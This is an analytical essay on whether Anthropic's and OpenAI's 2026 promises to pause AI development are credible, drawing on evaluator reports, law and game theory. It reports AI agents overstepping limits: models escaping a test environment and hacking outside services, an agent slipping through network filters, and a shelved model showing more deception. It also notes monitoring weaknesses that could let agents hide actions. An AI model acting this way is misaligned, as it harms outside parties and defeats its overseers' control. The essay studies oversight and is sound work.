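| November 2 | It had failed to notice one in time before, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
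| November 10 | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

The day before the last of these filings, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about the company's whole research program.

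It makes sense to count expectations because test scores show how fast research was going some months ago, so a company that waits for them will act late. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a forecast. The November 10 filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and Anthropic redacted the forecasts METR saw. A company that is free to count expectations could declare a threshold met early or delay declaring it.

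### What the declaration required

The declaration committed Anthropic to a set of safety projects but did not require a pause. Under the plan in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company must pursue ambitious research on security against the best-funded attackers, set up the searchable records of AI development described in its roadmap, and test its models systematically for bad aims, partly by examining their internal workings. Zinner describes the plan in the version in force in November in much the same terms.

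Before Anthropic declared the threshold met, it had already completed another of the required steps, which was to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outside hackers it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal, which covered its filters against chemical and biological weapons, as completed on October 6. Anthropic had also launched the security research projects by April. One would hope for this kind of advance preparation, but it means that the declaration itself changed less.

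The most useful new obligation may be the procedural requirement that Anthropic report on all these projects and have a disinterested outside expert review its reports. Under version 3.0, the reviewer sees everything except what the company is legally required or entitled to withhold. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

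The declaration also makes the promise to delay relevant, since that promise covers models capable of this kind of acceleration. But Anthropic must delay only if it also has the evidence version 3.0 requires, either of its own lead or of its rivals' safety. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic wrote only that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

Under version 2.2, a similar finding would have required at least ASL-4 security, the level meant to stop state-backed thieves, and a written argument that the risks were acceptable. The old threshold concerned the growth of effective compute, while the new one concerns capabilities, so the comparison is inexact. Even so, the 2026 change lets Anthropic admit that a threshold has been met without promising something it thinks impossible, and it gives outsiders who hear that admission much less reason to expect that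 anything will slow down.

### What embedded evaluators can check

As a partial remedy, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) to admitting embedded evaluators, even if other companies did not. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

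Evaluators inside a company help observers tell a genuine exception from an excuse, because they can check things that readers of its reports can't. They can see whether staff ran a promised test, whether a filter was switched on, and whether a score in the public report matches the company's records. A permanent team might have noticed a gap in the filters before eleven months had passed. It could also compare the private discussion of a threshold with the public one, as METR did.

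Evaluators invited in by an AI developer can't make it act on what they find, whereas government bank supervisors can fine a bank that ignores them or restrict its business. If their agreement with the developer allows it, evaluators can report that it has reached a trigger and carried on, but the developer still decides whether to stop. It could also decline to renew their access.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to report that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

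A company that wants AI to progress more slowly has a sincere reason to keep its research methods from competitors, but any company also has a commercial reason, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the redactions. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all, and accepted the redactions if they were what it took to get a report. He also endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which could get the evidence to legislators without publishing it.

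Evaluators have worked inside AI companies with less interference. Earlier in 2026, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, and what might happen if the agents acted against their developers' wishes. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. In that project, METR asked less about how each company improves its models, which is the information a rival would most want. So redactions may be heaviest when an evaluation concerns the pace of progress.

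### Whether the evaluators are independent

Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that some in the industry reject METR as a judge because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. More generally, many safety research groups employ former staff of AI companies, use those companies' models for free, and take money from funders concerned about human extinction. A competitor might fear that an evaluator with ties to Anthropic would be lenient toward Anthropic and hard on everyone else.

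METR took no payment from Anthropic for its 2026 assessment, but it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyze data. Anthropic's rules for reviewing Risk Reports bar it from choosing a reviewer with a financial interest in the company, or individuals with close personal relationships there. The rules also say that reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and success. These rules exclude reviewers with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they still allow an evaluator that expects to lose its access if it is too critical.

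When an evaluator may depend on the company it judges, its favorable findings are less believable than its findings against the company. Suppose a threshold has an even chance of having been crossed, and an independent evaluator judges correctly 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that there is a 30 percent chance that a particular evaluator will say the threshold hasn't been crossed simply because the company wants that answer. If this evaluator says the threshold hasn't been crossed, there is still a 28 percent chance that it has, compared with 10 percent for an evaluator known to be independent. If this evaluator says the threshold has been crossed, readers can be 90 percent confident in that finding, the same as with an independent evaluator.

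METR's criticism of the August report was unwelcome in this sense, so its ties to Anthropic are a weak reason to dismiss it. The estimate of a doubled pace is harder to classify, because it made Anthropic look closer to danger but also more impressive to investors shortly before a sale of shares. The objection remains serious for a verdict that no trigger has been reached and the company can safely carry on, which is the verdict that matters most to a promise to pause.

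Using several evaluators with different funders would help, especially if rivals chose some of them. Longer contracts that the company could not end early would also help, but neither change would give the evaluators power over the decision itself.

### What boards, contracts and laws can enforce

A board can order a pause if it has the information and is willing to fight for that decision. At Anthropic, the need for approval from the board and the trust works somewhat like the penalty for overriding the central bank in Lohmann's model, because the chief executive has to persuade other people before relying heavily on the argument about competitors. But if the board and the trust approve, nothing in the policy prevents the company from proceeding. OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 that a board's legal authority may not be enough when staff and a major partner oppose it.

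Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This protects directors who want to give up revenue for safety, but does little to force reluctant directors to do so, because Delaware law allows only shareholders with a large enough stake, not the people endangered by an AI model, to sue over how the directors strike this balance.

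A contract could add a penalty of almost any size for breaking a safety commitment. A published safety policy is usually not a contract, since no particular person has given anything in exchange for it. A developer could change that by promising a large customer to keep certain safeguards, or by agreeing to forfeit a deposit if an evaluator found that it had ignored a trigger. A court could then enforce payment, although it would be less likely to order the company to stop training a model. The two sides could also agree to cancel the contract, and a customer who wants the product may be glad to do so. A developer that wants to be believed should therefore choose another party that would be reluctant to release it from the commitment.

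Existing law is better at punishing false statements than at compelling a pause. Anthropic made its November declaration in a document for investors, who can sue over material falsehoods in such filings. This may help explain why the filings became more candid so quickly. California's 2025 law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A phrase such as "less than a factor of 2" would be hard to challenge under that ban, because it was literally true on the company's own estimate.

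The California law requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has written a separate document to meet its legal obligations. A promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore fall outside the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. Olson reported that in September 2026 many expected Anthropic to seek a valuation of $2 trillion. For a company of that size, the fine would add almost nothing to P in the follow-through rule, and most of its effect would come from the publicity.

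The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice explains how to do this, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. Signatories make a conditional commitment to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable under criteria they have set in advance. Since August 2026 the regulator, the European Commission, has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

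The European Commission can examine a model for sale in Europe without the developer's invitation and order it off the market, which no evaluator or trust can do. But it has hardly used these powers, and the companies still write their own criteria and make the first judgment. The EU AI Act also generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so how far it reaches a model used only in-house is open to dispute. A company speeding up its research with AI may keep its most important models in-house for months.

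## Pauses carried out after earlier promises were dropped

Outsiders who can't enforce a promise to pause can still see what a company gives up. In 2026 OpenAI stopped parts of its training twice and withheld a model it had planned to release. Anthropic kept a model off the general market and gave up a military contract. These acts should restore more trust in either company's next promise if a company with no real commitment would have been unlikely to do the same.

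### Tying hands and sinking costs

James Fearon, who developed the model of audience costs, distinguished two kinds of costly signal in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A leader ties his hands by creating a penalty he will suffer only if he later backs down, for example by making a public threat. He sinks costs by incurring them at the start, regardless of what happens afterward, for example by mobilizing troops. A developer that publishes a pledge to pause is tying its hands. Once it has paused, the sales and research time it gave up are sunk costs, and people can consider them when judging its next promise.

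Suppose being believed is worth 6 to a committed developer and 3 to an uncommitted one. The committed developer gains more because it will need its staff and officials to cooperate when it pauses. If signaling commitment requires giving up 2, both developers will do it and observers will learn nothing. If it requires giving up 4, only the committed developer will do it, but it loses the 4 even if the trigger for a pause never arrives. A penalty of 4 for breaking a promise would also deter the uncommitted developer from making one, provided it expected to be tested, and the committed developer would never incur the penalty because it keeps its word.

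Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands brings a greater risk of war. In his model nobody bluffs with either kind of signal. Real leaders sometimes do, and he treated that as a puzzle. People may doubt that a developer that has already backed down would suffer much for doing so again, so it has to rely more on sunk costs.

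*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies these ideas to AI. The paper led to Toner's dispute with Sam Altman while she was on OpenAI's board. It adds two kinds of signal, installment costs and reducible costs. An actor incurs installment costs over time, for instance by submitting to continuing checks on its use of AI chips. It incurs reducible costs at the start but can recover them later, for instance by developing models that are easier to interpret.

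The main example of restraint in "Decoding Intentions" is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which meant giving up a chance to be first. The paper also credits OpenAI with publishing a frank account of the dangers of GPT-4, but argues that the rush that followed ChatGPT's release drowned out the message.

A large sacrifice doesn't always show commitment. An airline that grounds its fleet after a crash loses a lot of money, but an airline that cared only about profit might do the same, because a second crash would ruin the business. An action restores a company's credibility only to the extent that an uncommitted company would be unlikely to take it.

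### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in only a week later. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that on August 7 OpenAI announced it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that had not been involved in the break-ins. A critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

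OpenAI had promised to pause in this situation. Its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed it to pausing development at the critical threshold while it worked out further safeguards (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

Much of the stopped work was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The table's sources are OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and, for the August 28 restart, a later OpenAI post.

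| When | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the July incident | Use of frontier models in research clusters to run code or use tools that could reach the internet | A more limited and secure way of running code, which OpenAI restored fairly quickly |
| For two weeks after the incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's training | Other research and work on products |
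| Until August 28 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| From August 7 | Astra and cybersecurity work that did not meet stricter security rules | Work that met the rules; safety research had priority for moving to the new systems |

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but published no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, and it excludes the cost of the pause itself. The delay to Astra's release probably mattered more. A spokesperson told Fortune that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause and partly because of extra safety work.

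OpenAI also took on the continuing expense of new monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. This installment cost is more persuasive than a short pause if OpenAI keeps paying it, but outsiders can't easily see whether it does.

The two-week pause is weak evidence of commitment, because almost any company would stop to repair its systems after its models had hacked five outside services. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits and harsher laws. Members of Congress were already calling for new measures, and an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website discusses one proposal, an AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it had stopped some work immediately after the incident.

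OpenAI's handling of Astra is better evidence. OpenAI acted on preliminary tests, when a company looking for an excuse to continue could have asked for more tests first. It also held back its largest run for ten more days after announcing the two-week pause on August 18. If a committed developer was certain to make the two-week pause and an uncommitted one was 80 percent likely to, the pause would raise the probability that OpenAI is committed from 50 percent to only 56 percent. If a committed developer was 80 percent likely to hold back the largest run as well, and an uncommitted one 40 percent, that decision alone would raise the probability from 50 percent to 67 percent.

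OpenAI kept its promise only in part, since smaller training runs continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the pause, it also said it would revise the framework that contains this promise, because models were reaching thresholds mostly written in 2023. The company says the new version will cover more of the training process. If the new version also loosens the duty to pause, the August pause will be a poor guide to what OpenAI does next time.

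On September 3 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had designated as critical. It had said that only a small group of trusted testers would get the most powerful hacking abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI itself had judged that the safeguards were now good enough. It had never presented the slowdown as a threat to the product. When it announced a pause in some of the work, it said it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

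### Staff, investors and scarce computers

OpenAI may also have paused to keep its staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists four recent departures, including the heads of ethics and of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

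If fear of resignations caused the pause, observers learn less about how much OpenAI's leaders value safety, but they still have some reason to expect another pause. In the follow-through rule, B + P ≥ C, the penalty P would have been high even if the benefit B was not. OpenAI's employees could make it high again if those who care about safety haven't left. But employees had used the same power in 2023 to reverse a decision by the board, so they may not always push for a pause.

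OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected share offerings, which could encourage a pause or discourage one. Investors dislike the prospect of lawsuits over rogue models, but they also dislike delayed products. It is hard to say which concern mattered more without access to the companies' private discussions with their bankers.

A shortage of computers is a less convincing explanation for the August pause. A company short of computers could train less to save capacity and describe the decision as caution. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because Astra was using so much capacity, but OpenAI announced this freeze after it had released Astra and restarted its largest run. The extra monitoring also made any shortage worse. Scarcity could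 have played a larger part in the pause that followed two weeks later. Records of what OpenAI did with the idle machines would help settle this.

### The September pause and the shelved model

The second pause followed a smaller incident. On September 20, an AI agent in training was trying to identify a person from biographical clues, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and tested the system further. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalized its behavior.

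OpenAI's wider pause lasted about a week. The company announced it around September 25 and resumed training on October 1 with internet access barred, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI did not publish what the pause cost. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and the company could presumably go on training less capable models.

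OpenAI reasoned that its safety case, the written argument for why training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. Because this assumption was false, OpenAI stopped other work that might depend on the same assumption, when it could have just fixed the gap and stopped the run in which it appeared. A conditional safety commitment ought to work this way, and a company trying to do as little as possible would probably have done less.

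OpenAI's week-long pause was short, and the company needed good publicity. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. OpenAI also said it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged, but this statement did not commit it to doing so.

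Outsiders also can't be sure how good the repairs were. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg notes that they had not verified this. An embedded evaluator could have checked both the fixes and the decision to restart.

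Also in late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

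Experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed OpenAI's decision. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar" that people debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes failed.

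Baronchelli's comparison also suggests that the decision is only limited evidence of concern for safety. A carmaker that cared about safety only for the sake of its profits would hold back that car too. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a bad product, and business customers might stop buying from the company that sold it. OpenAI gave up the sales it would have made from October, but it released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If it already expected to have that model ready within weeks, it lost little by shelving the earlier one. The decision would be stronger evidence if the model had worked well for customers and been dangerous mainly to other people.

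### Anthropic's restricted release

Anthropic faced something closer to that choice in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than earlier models, which made it valuable to customers but also dangerous to others. Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations for securing their software, under a program called Project Glasswing, and promised up to $100 million in free use. The restriction applied to deployment, so Anthropic could continue its research and training. On June 9 it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had given up most of the sales such a model could have brought in for about two months, though nobody outside the company knows how much they would have been worth.

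Anthropic may have had less flattering reasons to withhold the model. Describing a model as too dangerous to sell brings a great deal of free publicity. The company may also have lacked the computers to serve a large model to everyone, and it could have faced lawsuits if criminals had used the model. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. This evidence of real danger makes pure marketing a less likely explanation, but it also strengthens the legal motive.

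OpenAI followed a similar course in September when it limited access to Astra's hacking abilities. Once most companies routinely restrict such models, observers will learn little from seeing a company do so, and more from seeing one sell its model to everyone.

### Anthropic's claim that it did not need to pause

On August 14, a week after OpenAI first announced that it was pausing some work, Anthropic said that it would not need a pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, but they did not have to escape from a closed environment because the company had accidentally given them internet access.

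Anthropic broke no promise by carrying on, because six months earlier it had withdrawn its general pledge to pause. If its safeguards were good enough, a committed developer would have carried on too. But any developer that wanted to avoid a pause would have said its safeguards were good enough, so Anthropic's claim alone should hardly change what people believe. People would have to check the safeguards to know whether the claim is true, and the eleven-month gap in the company's weapons filters is a good reason to do so.

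Anthropic's argument for continuing had also changed. In February it argued that less careful developers would set the pace if it paused alone, but now it argued that its safeguards were good enough. The February argument had weakened a little by mid-August because Anthropic's main American rival had slowed part of its work, although other companies were still going ahead. If either argument is enough to justify continuing, a company will seldom lack a justification.

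### What the Pentagon dispute revealed

Anthropic's firmest stand of the year was over military use of its model Claude, not over pausing. Its contract with the U.S. Department of Defense, worth up to $200 million, barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose and gave the company until February 27, 2026, to agree. It had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could also cost the company business with other military contractors.

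Dario Amodei publicly refused the day before the deadline. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Anthropic went to court but did not remove the two limits.

Most companies would probably have given way to that much pressure from a government, so the refusal is clearly a costly signal. Some of the usual doubts still apply, since Anthropic's employees might have rebelled if it had yielded, and the refusal won public sympathy. The Claude app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend. But Anthropic couldn't have counted on that support, while the government had told it plainly what it stood to lose.

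Three days before the deadline, Anthropic had published the policy that withdrew its pledge to pause. In the same week, the same leaders kept one commitment under severe pressure and dropped another when no trigger had forced them to choose. Observers who thought of commitment as a single trait would have had reason both to raise and to lower their estimate of Anthropic's commitment.

The two decisions make more sense if Anthropic's leaders apply different standards to them. They seem to judge limits on how customers use Claude by what Anthropic is willing to take part in, and a pause by what would result. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and said that it contained similar limits. Anthropic must have known that a competitor might take its place and that refusing might not change what the military could do, but it still refused. When it considered pausing, it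 treated the fact that others would carry on as a decisive reason not to act alone.

Goldfien and colleagues found that a decision on one subject is most informative about another when the losses are similar. Anthropic risked money and the government's goodwill by refusing the Pentagon, as it would by pausing. But it could keep training new models throughout the dispute, so it did not have to fall behind its competitors, which is what it fears most from a pause. After February, there is therefore much more reason to trust Anthropic's limits on the use of its models, but only slightly more reason to trust a promise to stop developing them.

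Similarly, OpenAI's pauses of a week or two to repair its security are weak evidence that it would accept a much longer pause.

### Whether a weaker record leaves more to gain

Axios described the events of August as "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two companies in public. OpenAI's pause isn't stronger evidence of commitment just because people didn't expect it. They might have been surprised because few of them knew about the security problems that made the pause necessary.

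How much credibility a company gains from a pause depends partly on how much it already had, and the gain is greatest when observers are unsure about the company. Suppose a pause triples the odds that a company is committed. If observers had put the chance at 5 percent, it rises to 14 percent. A chance of 37 percent rises to 64 percent, and one of 90 percent rises to 96 percent. A company that observers already trust can therefore gain little, and one they strongly doubt would need several such pauses before they thought it was probably committed.

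A weak record also makes people look harder for other motives behind a pause. If this suspicion means the pause multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, the developer at 37 percent reaches only 47 percent. OpenAI could reduce the suspicion by letting outsiders see how it decided when to stop and when to restart.

Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. Her praise also supports the pause's credibility, because she is less likely than an ally of OpenAI to have overlooked a selfish motive, though she had no inside knowledge of the decision.

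### Experiments on repairing trust

A company that has backed down also has to decide how to explain itself. Psychologists have run experiments on apologies, denials and new promises, mostly those made by individuals who had let someone down.

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues showed people recorded interviews with an applicant for an accounting job. The applicant's former employer had accused her of filing an incorrect tax return. Some participants heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough (a failure of competence), and others heard that she had done it deliberately to please a client (a failure of integrity). She then either apologized or denied responsibility.

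An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation concerned competence, but less when it concerned integrity. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that people accept that someone good at a job can still make a mistake, so an admission does limited harm and the regret helps. But people tend to think that only a dishonest person does something dishonest, so they see an admission as proof of dishonesty. When evidence of guilt came out later, though, the applicant was better off if she had apologized than if she had denied the accusation.

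Companies therefore have a reason to describe a reversal as a mistake, whatever really happened. Anthropic's Sam Bowman admitted a failure of competence when he wrote that the company had misjudged future conditions. Critics such as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accuse it of a failure of integrity in how its staff had described the pledge. Denying that charge outright might work for a while, but former employees can talk, and lawsuits can expose private messages. Altman testified about "misunderstandings", but several former colleagues gave competing accounts under oath.

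*When More Blame Is Better Than Less* (2006), a follow-up by Kim and three colleagues, compared different kinds of apology. After a failure of competence, people responded better to someone who accepted all the blame, but after a failure of integrity, they responded better to someone who partly blamed outside pressure. An AI company that blames its competitors may therefore regain trust for reasons that have little to do with whether they were to blame. Evidence is a better test of such an explanation than how reasonable it sounds.

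In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had participants play a game in which they could pass money to a partner in each round. The money grew, and the partner chose whether to return a share or keep it all. The partner behaved selfishly at first and fairly later. His later fairness restored trust if he had only been selfish, but if he had also lied about what he would do, trust never fully recovered, even when he apologized, promised to change and behaved well in every remaining round.

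People seem to treat deception as a separate offense that good conduct doesn't erase, so a company may not be able to make up for a deceptive reversal by keeping enough later promises. It therefore matters a great deal whether Anthropic's leaders meant the original pledge when they made it. If they did, a few real pauses could win back most of the people they disappointed, but if evidence appeared that they never did, even a long series of pauses might not be enough.

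Schweitzer and colleagues also found that a promise to change made trust return faster, though it helped less after deception. So a company that has paused has some reason to make a new promise, if it expects to keep it. OpenAI took a cautious step in this direction when it said it would probably pause again. It could say more, for example by naming the kinds of security failure that would make it stop.

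In *When Talk Is Not Cheap* (2002), William Bottom, Kevin Gibson and colleagues tested whether words were enough to restore cooperation after one player had broken it off. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. Apologies and explanations helped to restore cooperation. Penance, in which the offender gave something up to make amends, helped significantly more, and even small amends had an effect.

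Most of the sacrifices OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 were not penance in this sense. A pause may protect the public, but it does not compensate a researcher who took a job, or an official who put off writing a law, because of a promise the company later withdrew. Anthropic could let such employees leave without losing their shares. Either company could support a law binding it to the promise it once made voluntarily, or pay for outside testing through a fund it did not control.

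The players in these games were individuals playing for small sums, and a company has more to gain from a convincing show of regret. The experiments measured whether people trusted again, not whether that trust was justified. A company that doesn't intend to keep its promises can make small amends too, so people who relied on its last promise should ask for more than it would take to reassure them.

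## Threatening to stop alone and offering to stop together

A developer that stops work hurts the people who depend on its models and usually helps its competitors. Customers lose a product or wait longer for a better one, and investors lose revenue. A government that uses the models loses a supplier and may worry about falling behind China. Olson reported that global markets dipped on the Monday after four AI companies endorsed slower development over a weekend in September 2026, as investors considered how a slowdown would affect economies that relied on AI for growth.

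A company can put some pressure on customers, investors and officials by threatening to stop, but only if they can't easily replace the company. In February 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Businesses can also switch developers. In July, a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) at roughly 40 percent lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

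If a developer threatens to stop unless its rivals adopt stricter safeguards, they can refuse and take its customers. The more firmly they believe the threat, the more they expect to gain by refusing. An offer to stop if they stop too would instead give them time for safety work without a competitor moving ahead, which they can't get alone.

By June 2026, Anthropic had offered to stop together with other developers. Its research institute wrote in an essay that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic wanted several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. It also said that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

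### How much trust a joint pause needs

In the following game, two developers each decide whether to pause without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are invented.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 4 each | Developer 0, rival 3 |
| Developer continues | Developer 3, rival 0 | 2 each |

This is an assurance game, like the stag hunt. Each developer prefers to pause if the other pauses (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and to continue if the other continues (2 rather than 0). So each will do what it expects the other to do.

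If a developer threatened to stop alone and carried out the threat, a rival that continued anyway would get a payoff of 3 instead of 2. If the developer instead offered to do whatever the rival does, the rival would get 4 by pausing and 2 by continuing.

The rival also has to believe the offer. Let p be the probability the rival assigns to the developer pausing. The rival's expected payoff is 4p if it pauses and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, if it continues. Pausing is at least as good as continuing when p is two thirds or more. The next table applies this to the earlier example of a developer that backs down and then keeps its promises.

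| What the rival has seen | Expected follow-through | Rival's payoff if it pauses | Rival's payoff if it continues | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 62.5% | 2.50 | 2.63 | Continue |
| One reversal | 34% | 1.36 | 2.34 | Continue |
| The reversal, then two follow-throughs | 57% | 2.28 | 2.57 | Continue |
| The reversal, then three follow-throughs | 75% | 3.00 | 2.75 | Pause |

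After the reversal, the rival doesn't change its behavior until the developer has followed through three times. A developer that is slowly regaining trust may therefore see no response from its rivals for a long time and conclude too early that its record doesn't matter to them.

The developer and its rival must each expect the other to pause. A joint pause is even harder to achieve with more companies. Suppose there are four, and the pause fails if any one of them continues. Each company must then believe there is at least a two-thirds chance that the other three will all pause. If those three decide independently, each has to be about 87 percent likely to pause.

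A developer could try stopping first. In this game, a rival that sees it stop and trusts it to stay stopped would rather join than race ahead, but if the rival doesn't join, the developer gets nothing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a less risky way to influence competitors. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This gives rivals a reason to copy safeguards that attract staff. A long pause might also attract some people, but others would leave for companies still building new models.

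### What verification and penalties change

Changing the payoffs changes how much trust the companies need.

| Version of the game | Both pause | Both continue | Pausing alone | Continuing alone | Chance of the other pausing that makes a pause worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 67% |
| Companies slow down instead of pausing | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Penalty of 1 for continuing | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 33% |
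| Verification exposes cheating quickly | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 25% |
| Racing ahead alone pays more | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 | Never worthwhile |
| Racing pays more, but the penalty is 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Always worthwhile |

Verification helps because a developer that finds it has paused alone can resume work before it falls far behind. The developer's credibility after one reversal, 34 percent, is then enough. This depends on how quickly breaches are reported. If an embedded evaluator could report a breach only after months of negotiation over redactions, the developer that kept its word would lose almost as much as it would without verification.

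A slowdown requires less trust than a pause because each company risks less. At 57 percent, the rival would join the developer in a slowdown but not in a pause. Companies that distrust one another might therefore start with small joint steps, although they would gain less from them.

If racing ahead alone is worth 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A rival that is certain the developer will pause still does better by continuing, so the developer can't persuade it to stop even with a perfect reputation. The rival will stop only if it faces a penalty for continuing, or if verification is good enough to remove most of the gain from cheating.

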